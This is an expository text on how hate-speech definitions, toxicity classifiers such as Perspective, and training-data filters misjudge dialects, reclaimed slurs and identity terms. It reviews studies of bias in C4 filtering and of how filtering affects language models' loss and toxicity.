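Defenders of free speech object to broad definitions mainly because of who gets to apply them. Terms such as "hateful" or "disrespectful" leave room for judgement, and the judge may be a hostile government or a nervous company. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *HATE* (2018) that authorities have often used hate speech laws against minorities and dissidents, the people these laws are meant to protect. She prefers counterspeech, which means answering hateful views instead of banning them. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, raised the same concern about AI in February 2024, when it reviewed six leading systems and criticised the companies' usage policies as excessively broad.

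Étienne Brown offers a positive argument as well, based on why people speak. They want to be heard, form relationships and influence politics. Moderation that favours one viewpoint takes some of that influence away from people who hold the other. Brown extends this to demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but stops recommending it, because a post that almost nobody sees loses most of its value to its author.

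Supporters of broader definitions start from the position of the people under attack. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron describes a Muslim man out walking with his children when they see a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or speak to them. The children ask what it means. A definition limited to threats and incitement would not cover this sign. In Waldron's view, though, it not only offends the family but also signals to them that they cannot count on being treated as ordinary members of society, and to people who share its hostility that they are not alone.

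Supporters can also use the argument about being heard for their own side. If abuse drives Muslims off a forum, they lose their audience there, just as they would if a moderator deleted their posts. A neutral rule that allows the abuse then protects only the speech of people who can bear to stay.

Much of this dispute is about facts. Strossen's argument is stronger where officials or programs penalise minorities more often, and Waldron's where abuse drives people out of public life. Both can happen on the same platform, and a broader rule there would protect some members of a minority and silence others.

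Neither argument is about training data. Deleting a hateful page from a model's training data doesn't remove it from public view, so Waldron's argument gives more support to controls on what a model writes to its users. The deletion doesn't silence the page's author either. But Brown points out that users have an interest in receiving information, and they lose something if a filter removes a community's own writing before the model can learn from it.

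## How a toxicity classifier turns disagreement into one score

A toxicity classifier gives every text a single score, even when people disagree about it. Developers build one by collecting comments, asking several raters to label each, merging the labels into one answer and training a program to predict that answer. They then choose a threshold score above which text is treated as toxic.

Developers lose most of the disagreement among raters when they merge the labels into one. Suppose ten raters, two of them gay, read a post in which a gay man greets his friends with a reclaimed slur. Six of the raters who are not gay call the post toxic, while the other two and both gay raters call it harmless. The post is labelled "toxic" by six votes to four, and the training data keep that label but no record of who disagreed.

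The two insiders could have changed the result only if four or five of the outsiders had voted "toxic". With five insiders and five outsiders, each group voting in the same proportions as before, about four of the ten would have called the post toxic, and its label would have been "harmless". The label therefore depends on whom the developers recruited as well as on the post.

Some developers train on the share of raters who called a text toxic, here 0.6, instead of the majority's answer. This preserves how much the raters disagreed, but not who disagreed, and applying a threshold of 0.5 turns the 0.6 back into "toxic".

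During training, the program scores each comment, compares its score with the label and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. The labels are its only information about what toxicity is, so any feature that is more common in comments labelled toxic can raise a score. If the feature is harmless, its link to toxicity is a spurious correlation, which means that it appears in the training data but doesn't hold in general.

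Such links have two main sources. Raters may misread a dialect and label harmless comments as toxic. Even when the labels are correct, the names of some groups may appear unusually often in toxic comments because abusive commenters name the people they attack.

### When a group's name raises the score

An invented example shows how correct labels can mislead a classifier. Of 1,000 comments, 100 are toxic and 900 are harmless. A group's name appears in 5 per cent of the toxic comments and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 5 toxic and 9 harmless comments with the name. The probability that a comment with the name is toxic is therefore

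P(toxic | name) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 0.36

The name alone raises the probability from 10 to 36 per cent. If a classifier relied only on the name, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would remove all 14 comments, although 9 of them, or 64 per cent, are harmless. A threshold of 0.5 would keep all 14, including the 5 toxic ones. *Toxicity on Social Media During the 2022 Mpox Public Health Emergency* mentions the same trade-off as a limitation of its Perspective results, because a lower threshold catches more toxic tweets but also flags more harmless ones.

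Real classifiers also use the other words in a sentence, which usually helps. But a short sentence such as "I am gay" has few other words that could lower its score.

Jigsaw's own researchers documented the problem early. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The table shows how often the comments mentioned some identities. The last column applies the calculation above, assuming that 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set. Its figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

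| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

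By this estimate, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than wrong on these data, so training did little to weaken that association. It would still have been wrong about "I am a gay man", which early versions scored as highly toxic.

The public could see such errors in Perspective soon after its launch. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 Perspective scored "I am a white man" at 0.66 and "I am a white woman" at 0.77. Users also noticed that short texts tended to score higher, which may be why even "I am a white man" scored above 0.5. The same study found that Perspective had improved greatly by 2020.

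### Jigsaw's attempts to correct the bias

Dixon and colleagues tried to weaken the link between identity mentions and toxicity by adding harmless text. They took 4,620 passages containing the affected words from Wikipedia articles, assuming that an encyclopedia is rarely toxic. They had 1,000 of these labelled as a check, and 99.5 per cent were harmless. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

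To test the result, they put 51 identity mentions into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared each word's false positive rate, the share of its harmless sentences that the classifier flagged, with the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the overall rate, FPRₜ is the rate for the word *t*, and the sum covers all the words. If the overall rate is 0.10 and the rate for "gay" is 0.45, that word adds 0.35. A classifier that made this mistake equally often for every word would have a total of 0.

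The added passages reduced the total by 29 per cent. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages increased it slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not just from having more data. The classifier remained almost exactly as good at separating toxic from harmless comments overall. But most of the inequality remained, and the correction covered only words the researchers had thought to list.

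A standard measure of quality can miss this kind of bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that gives comments with "short" much higher scores than comments with "tall", whether they are toxic or not. It ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 93 per cent of the time when both contain "short", and equally often when both contain "tall". When the comments are mixed, as they are when a filter applies one threshold to all of them, the figure falls to 79 per cent because harmless comments with "short" now outrank toxic ones with "tall".

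In a follow-up from Jigsaw, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced several measures that detect such shifts without a threshold. One compares harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't. They also published a large set of real comments labelled for identity mentions, since template sentences are much simpler than what people write. Jigsaw then ran a public competition on reducing the bias. Hartmann and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of Perspective, note that commercial providers rarely publicise their own failures in this way.

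Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues at Google (2019) tried another approach in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, asking how a text's score changes when only the identity term changes. Toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. One of the three remedies they propose, "blindness", hides from the classifier which group a text names. The two sentences then score the same, but the classifier could also miss real differences, because a stereotype that is insulting about one group may be meaningless about another.

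The harm from a biased score also depends on how people use it. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators instead use the scores to decide which comments to review first, those people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

### Raters who misread a dialect

Balancing the data helps only if the labels are right. If raters mistake harmless dialect for abuse, collecting more comments in that dialect and giving them to the same raters will add more wrong labels.

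In African-American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective scored the AAE sentence 0.95 and the other 0.06. Perspective gave 0.07 to "What's up, bro!" and 0.90 to the greeting "Wussup" followed by the form of the n-word ending in "-a".

To find out where such scores come from, the researchers trained one classifier on each of two widely used sets of labelled tweets. A separate program estimated from each tweet's words whether it was in AAE or White-aligned English (WAE). A false positive was a tweet that a classifier labelled offensive or abusive but the raters had not.

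| Training data | False positives, AAE | False positives, WAE | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets, label "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 99,996 tweets, label "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on WAE, yet it flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that raters had not considered offensive. The raters had called most tweets in this set offensive, especially those in AAE, so a classifier that flagged almost everything in AAE would usually agree with them. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

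Raters' misunderstandings may not be the only cause. The tweets in the smaller set came from a search that started with 1,000 terms from HateBase, a database of hate speech, and raters labelled 83 per cent of the tweets as offensive or hateful. A search like this finds many tweets with words such as the n-word but few ordinary tweets by the same people, so AAE could look toxic in the data even if every label were correct. The words used to identify tweets as AAE also included "ass" and the n-word, so the figures are weak evidence about how classifiers treat AAE grammar.

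Sap and colleagues then applied both classifiers to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier rated AAE tweets as offensive about twice as often as WAE tweets (38.7 against 18.5 per cent). The gap was smaller among people who had reported their race in a survey, with 20.0 per cent of tweets by African Americans rated offensive and 13.5 per cent of tweets by white people. A smaller gap is plausible, since many African Americans write in AAE only sometimes or not at all. Neither set of tweets had human labels, so the researchers had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

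The pattern extends beyond these two sets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, compared the results for AAE and standard American English, and found signs of racial bias in all five sets.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues examined the raters more directly, collecting five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group of raters saw only the tweet, another also learned its probable dialect, and a third had to consider the author's likely race. Raters could answer "no", "maybe" or "yes", scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

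When asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone, raters who saw only the tweet gave an average score of 0.55. The average was 0.44 both for raters who were also given the dialect and for those who considered the author's likely race. The share who answered "yes" fell from 42.5 per cent to 33.1 per cent with the dialect and 30.1 per cent with the likely race. Raters who considered race were also less likely to find AAE tweets offensive to themselves, but the dialect alone made no significant difference to those answers.

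A sentence of background changed many labels, but the new labels may not all have been better. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no panel of African American English speakers whose answers could show whether the new labels were better.

### Mock insults and queer slang

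Many LGBTQ people use insults playfully, partly to practise coping with real hostility. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

That comparison does not by itself prove that Perspective made an error. Perspective's definition of toxicity is largely about rudeness, and white nationalists can argue politely for expelling their neighbours, while drag queens may swear often. Someone could apply that definition correctly and still rate the drag queens as more toxic. Dias Oliva and colleagues found better evidence of error by reading the tweets, which showed that Perspective failed to detect when conventionally offensive words had a different meaning among LGBTQ speakers.

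In the study by Dorn and colleagues, the transgender and non-binary raters considered 15.5 per cent of the texts containing slurs harmful if an insider had written them, and 82.4 per cent harmful if an outsider had.

In 464 of the texts, the wording showed that the author was an insider, for example by using "us" for the group. Of those that Perspective flagged, raters considered only 8 per cent harmful. For Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, the figure was 4 per cent. Such errors were likely because few of the selected texts were harmful. But Perspective was also too lenient in some cases, missing more than half of the texts that raters considered harmful when they assumed that the authors were outsiders.

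Dorn and colleagues also found that the choice of slur explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in the raters' answers, but at least 19 per cent of the variation in scores from three language models that had no information about the author. Telling Meta's Llama 2 that an insider had written the text did not by itself improve its F1 score, which was 0.30 compared with 0.31 before. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised the score to 0.53. Some of these older models' errors therefore came from how the researchers prompted them.

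Quotation and imitation cause similar mistakes. Chance and colleagues describe a post that mocked self-declared Nazis by imitating their strings of slurs. Perspective's score for the post was 0.62 higher than the share of raters who would have reported it if an insider had written it. Another post, which contained the n-word, paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, but only readers who know the song can recognise the paraphrase.

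Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers. One was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments and used to filter Dolma, an open collection of training text for language models. The other was designed to detect implicit hate speech. Both gave their highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs, but they could score drag slang just as highly, including "throw shade" (to insult somebody subtly) and "drag family" (a group of performers who support one another). Much of this slang comes from Black and Latino communities. The researchers suspect that the classifiers also treat the c-word, which is used as praise in queer slang, as the misogynistic slur it is in mainstream usage.

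### Insults and identities from seven countries

Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. "Tamilian" means someone from India's Tamil-speaking south, and a list of American identity terms would not include it. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such words without a list, using 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines.

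For each country, they first looked for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic and also more typical of that country than of the others. They found between 260 and 666 words per country. Some were insults, while others were harmless words that either wrongly raised Perspective's score or happened to appear near insults.

To separate these cases, they took 33 sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", replaced "person" with each word, and recorded the change in score. "Bastard" should make any sentence more toxic, while "journalist" should make little difference. They then grouped words that had similar effects. In India, "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist" fell into a group that raised scores most for sentences in the middle of the scale, where a single word is most likely to move the text across a threshold.

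As well as penalising Indians for naming their communities, Perspective gave low scores to insults that most Indian readers would recognise. It gave "Motherfucker, let it go!" a score of 0.97, but only 0.10 when a Hindi word with the same meaning replaced the English one. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists that combines "press" and "prostitutes", scored 0.18, but the same sentence scored 0.71 with "prostitutes in the press" instead.

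Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people from each country to check whether the words were offensive. In India, people rated the group containing "muslim" and "feminist" about as inoffensive as words that hardly affected Perspective's scores, which supports the view that Perspective was wrong. In Nigeria, however, people found the corresponding group, including "feminist" and "africans", more offensive than the researchers had expected, and slightly more offensive than a group meant to contain local insults. The Nigerian group also included words such as "maggot", so its average may not reflect opinions about feminists. But the result shows why outsiders can't simply decide which of a classifier's associations are errors.

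### Perspective as a measuring instrument

Researchers can compare Perspective's scores with people's judgements, but Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were or fully explain how it selected its data. As Hartmann and colleagues note, outsiders therefore can't establish whether high scores for AAE come from the raters, their instructions or the comments they saw. Their 2026 review of 241 papers is mainly an argument based on earlier research, but the problems it describes affect many of those papers.

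Perspective's definition assumes that toxic comments make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite several findings that complicate this assumption. People spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. On Twitter, toxic conversations tended to attract more replies than others. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* found that more toxic tweets by members of the US Congress received more retweets, whichever party the tweets were about.

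The evidence counts against treating "likely to make someone leave" as a property of the text, since the effect depends on the reader. Abuse may still drive people away. Retweets don't capture the reactions of people who have already left, and a post that entertains a thousand readers may drive out the ten it attacks.

The raters' instructions were also broader than the published definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive readers away, but raters could label a comment toxic for either reason. "Happy birthday, you old idiot" is rude but unlikely to drive a friend away. "The moderators are closing this forum tonight" will make people leave but isn't rude. A rater could have labelled either comment toxic, although neither meets the definition.

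The scores are easy to misread because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in most real text. Suppose a score is an accurate probability for such a collection. To apply it where only one comment in ten is toxic, we convert the score *s* to odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), and multiply by 1/9. A score of 0.8 gives odds of 4, which become 4/9, a probability of 31 per cent. A score of 0.9 becomes 50 per cent. In the invented example above, the group's name was five times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. With scores normalised on an evenly split collection, the name alone would produce a score of 0.83, although only 36 per cent of the comments containing it were toxic.

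Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. The updates were reasonable, because slurs change and some old scores were wrong, but they made results from different years hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which Luiza Pozzobon and others rescored the original prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed in the other direction, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. Rescoring also reordered a toxicity ranking of 37 language models. A new model could therefore appear safer than an old one because researchers had tested it later.

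Researchers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, which can hide Perspective's errors. If it mistakes harmless posts by gay writers for toxic ones and the filter deletes them, the model produces fewer sentences like them. Perspective then gives the model's output lower toxicity scores, and the developer takes this as success. The scores would have improved in the same way if the filter had deleted only real abuse, so the developer can't tell from them which kind of text was removed.

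Switching to another classifier helps only if it doesn't share the same errors. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, and its documentation warns that it may score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". To find out what a filter has wrongly removed, developers need to have people read some of the deleted text, or to test separately how well the model handles the affected groups' language.

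## What is lost when training data are filtered

Researchers have used both of these methods on C4, a collection of web text used to train many language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the pages that a filter had deleted from C4. Welbl and colleagues trained models on more and less heavily filtered versions of C4 and measured how well the models predicted text about different groups.

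Developers mostly use three kinds of filter. A word-list filter deletes every document that contains a forbidden word, and a toxicity classifier deletes every document that scores above a threshold. A quality filter keeps documents that resemble writing its developers consider good. They train a classifier to distinguish, for example, Wikipedia articles and books from random web pages, then delete the pages that look least like Wikipedia or a book.

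Suppose a clinic's website has a page called "Safer sex for gay men". A filter that removes every page containing a listed word would delete it if the list includes "sex". A toxicity classifier might score the page at 0.3, so a filter would delete it at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. A quality filter might keep the page if it reads like an encyclopedia article but delete it if it is a chatty list of questions and answers.

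### The pages that C4's word list deleted

The word list used to filter C4 was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Withholding a search suggestion does little harm, but C4's makers used the list to delete the whole of any page that contained a listed word.

The list reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, about 8 per cent, but the deleted documents contained 21 per cent of the text. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the documents that remained, presumably because a long text has more chances to include a listed word. A novel or a detailed article on sexual health is therefore more likely to be deleted than a short insult made up of unlisted words.

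Dodge and colleagues had a program sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 topics. Only 16 topics were largely sexual, and they accounted for 31 per cent of the documents. Other topics included science, medicine, law and politics.

Of the identity mentions the researchers checked, the list was most likely to remove those of sexual orientations. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of page the list was supposed to remove, but the researchers judged 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

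The list removed 42 per cent of documents in African-American English (AAE) and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English (WAE). Hispanic-aligned English is the variety typical of Hispanic users in the researchers' data.

Part of this difference may result from how it was measured, because the dialect program identifies AAE partly by "ass" and the n-word, which are also on the list. A page could therefore count as AAE because of the same word that got it deleted.

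The list also explains little of why AAE makes up only 0.07 per cent of documents in C4. If the list removed 42 per cent of AAE documents, their share without it would have been about 0.11 per cent. Most of the shortage must come from what people publish on the open web, what Common Crawl collects and C4's other filters, one of which kept only pages that a language detector gave at least a 99 per cent probability of being in English.

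Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond C4 and word lists. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied 12 open collections of training text and found that AAE made up as little as 0.007 per cent of documents. Most of the language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAE.

### Models trained on filtered text

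Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering also affects the finished model. They started with C4, from which the word list had already removed many pages, and scored every document with Perspective. For each of three thresholds (0.2, 0.1 and 0.05), they deleted the documents that scored above it and trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on the rest.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. It also gives each model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage.

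| Training data | Documents kept | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 34.9% |

These thresholds are far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues note would be advisable for moderating comments. Only 0.6 per cent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so filtering at 0.05 deleted about 130 documents for every one that scored that high.

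The model trained with the strictest filter predicted web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On documents with toxicity scores below 0.1, its loss was 0.17 per token higher than the unfiltered model's, which raises perplexity by nearly a fifth. On documents that scored 0.5 or more, its loss was 0.9 higher, which makes perplexity about two and a half times as high. The filter is meant to cause a large rise on toxic text, but the rise on harmless text is an unwanted side effect. People reading the models' output would hardly have noticed it, since raters found the filtered models' writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered model's.

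To test whether filtering affected groups equally, the researchers measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). After filtering, it rose more for female actors than for male actors, and more for sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans.

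The largest increase in loss was for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model predicted sentences about them best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. The filter therefore did more than worsen an existing weakness.

Filtering the training data widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77, a perplexity of about 118). Filtering raised the loss more for African American English than for White-aligned English.

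The direction of these effects is clearer than their size, because Welbl and colleagues show the increases for each group only in a chart. Their experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage came from deleting particular texts and how much from having less text. Any large cut may do most harm to dialects and topics that were already rare, so a model trained on a random 22 per cent of C4 would have helped to separate the two causes.

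### Mostly false alarms

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 outputs from each detoxified model and from the unfiltered one, with at least three raters per output. The ratings confirmed that detoxification reduced toxicity. But among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most of these high-scoring outputs were false positives.

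One such output described a beer "with a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90. Another advertised double bass lessons that covered "spiccato", a bowing technique, and scored 0.95. Both words begin with the letters of a slur for Hispanic people, which may be why Perspective gave these outputs high scores.

When detoxification works, false alarms should make up a larger share of a classifier's flags. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of toxic outputs and 2 per cent of harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic outputs and 18 harmless ones, so one flag in six is wrong. If filtering reduces the number of toxic outputs to 10, the same classifier flags 9 toxic outputs and about 20 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. A developer who then tries to lower the toxicity score further will mostly suppress harmless text.

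Much of that text may be about gay people. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of all the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1 per cent of those that scored above 0.5. Among outputs above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, the share containing "gay" was 30.2 per cent, and the share containing "muslim" was 11.7 per cent, up from 3.9 per cent for the unfiltered model.

The filtered model produced fewer outputs that scored high for toxicity, and those containing "gay" made up a larger share of them. This larger share doesn't mean that the model wrote about gay people more often. One of the researchers read 50 of the high-scoring outputs containing "gay" and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms, 34 per cent to be toxic and the rest to be unclear.

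Perspective also exaggerated the difference between dialects. When the most heavily filtered model continued tweets, its probability of toxicity was 0.22 for tweets in AAE and 0.14 for tweets in WAE. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave its continuations an average toxicity of only 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for WAE, a difference that could easily be chance. For the unfiltered model, the averages were 0.11 and 0.10. People who write in AAE may therefore get fewer abusive replies from a filtered model, even though it predicts their language less well. (The raters had no special instructions about reclaimed slurs, which Welbl and colleagues think a model shouldn't use anyway.)

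### Why a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Developers can also leave the training data alone and filter what the model writes. Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model write up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping as soon as a second classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. If none scored low enough, they kept the lowest-scoring of the four. This cut the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05.

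A similar method, which always picks the lowest-scoring of four texts, raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token for each group of actors and each ethnic group. These low and nearly equal figures do not rule out bias, because Welbl and colleagues proved that the loss can stay low even if an output filter is severely biased.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes a text *x* of *n* tokens. A filter accepts this text with probability *c*(*x*), and otherwise the model tries again. To stop the process from running forever, the filter accepts every text with at least some small probability ε. The probability that *x* is the text a user finally sees is then

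p′(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where *Z* is the average acceptance probability over everything the model writes. Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least ε, p′(*x*) is at least ε · *p*(*x*). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by *n* gives the loss per token:

new loss ≤ old loss − (1/n) · ln ε

Suppose a filter rejects three in four texts about female actors and accepts everything else. Here ε is 0.25, and if each text has 100 tokens, the loss on these texts rises by at most 1.386/100, or 0.014 per token. Users see about a quarter as many of these texts as before, but perplexity rises by no more than 1.4 per cent.

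Even if the filter accepts only one such text in 100 million, the loss rises by at most 0.18, because the filter lowers a document's probability only once and the loss averages that penalty over all the document's tokens.

The proof applies only to output filters. But a model that learned perfectly from another model's filtered outputs would have the same low loss and the same bias, so filtering training data could also cause bias that doesn't show up in the loss. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small difference doesn't show that a model is fair. Their own measurements may therefore understate how much less a filtered model writes about women and ethnic minorities.

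### Filters that remove more men

Not every filter affects marginalised groups most. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models. They ran seven of the filters they found on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each, which Common Crawl collected in August 2024. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, and used the online database Wikidata to find those people's gender and origin. They classed people as "post-colonial" if they came from formerly colonised countries or belonged to minorities such as African Americans.

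| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list based on HateBase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
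| Quality filter, similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. Their figures support this for C4's list and two of the classifiers, but not for Perspective, which removed nearly equal shares of all four groups. Perspective's figure for post-colonial women amounts to about six mentions per sample, too few to show either bias or equal treatment. The HateBase list removed mentions of post-colonial men at a slightly higher rate than mentions of Western women.

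Some of the text about women that filters removed was related to pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most commonly removed occupation among Western women, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily harmful.

The losses were also small compared with the existing imbalance. Women accounted for 21.5 per cent of mentions before filtering and would account for about 21.2 per cent after C4's list.

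These results are compatible with Welbl and colleagues' because the two studies used very different Perspective thresholds. A threshold of 0.8 removes the few sentences scored as very likely to be toxic, whereas 0.05 removes most documents, including many scored as probably harmless. At the lower threshold, even a slight tendency to score one group's texts higher can determine which ones are kept. Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted only people with Wikipedia pages, and didn't examine dialect or sexual orientation or train any models.

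The quality filters removed far more text than the others, and they removed more mentions of men than of women. They were poor at removing toxicity. The Wikipedia-based filter deleted 15 per cent of all sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged.

Quality filters can favour some writers over others. *AboutMe* (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to study what such filters keep. The filters favoured certain topics, such as news and media, and therefore people whose social roles involve those topics. Programs that select English pages also tended to leave out English writing from countries where English isn't the main language, especially in Asia. Suchin Gururangan and others found that the quality filter described for GPT-3 favoured writing from wealthier American postcodes and didn't track factual accuracy (cited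 in Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023).

### The case for keeping toxic text

Some researchers argue that developers should keep toxic text as well as the harmless text that filters delete, because a model needs examples of abuse to learn to recognise or avoid it.

Longpre and colleagues tested how filtering affects a model's ability to recognise toxicity. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on differently filtered versions of C4, then trained each one further on labelled examples before testing it. Unlike Welbl and colleagues, they started with C4 before the word list had been applied, so there was more toxic text to remove. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of that text.

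| Filter | Text kept | Recognition of toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the *least* toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4's word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

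Filtering made models slightly worse at recognising toxicity. With a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition by less than 2 per cent. The loss in recognition was larger at a threshold of 0.3, mainly on examples that people had written to fool classifiers. On the hardest of these tests, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

Filtered models also did 2.0 per cent worse on general questions, on average, at a threshold of 0.5, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models had less training data. Quality filters improved most question answering but increased toxic output, possibly because books score high on both quality and toxicity.

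Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers choose training data mainly to help models recognise toxic text, and reduce toxic output later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and argue that toxic training text can make this later step more effective.

Li and colleagues base their explanation on how a model represents concepts. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model represents more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for another concept, pushing the model away from toxicity will also disturb the other concept. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that a rare concept overlapped less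 with others as they added more training examples of it.

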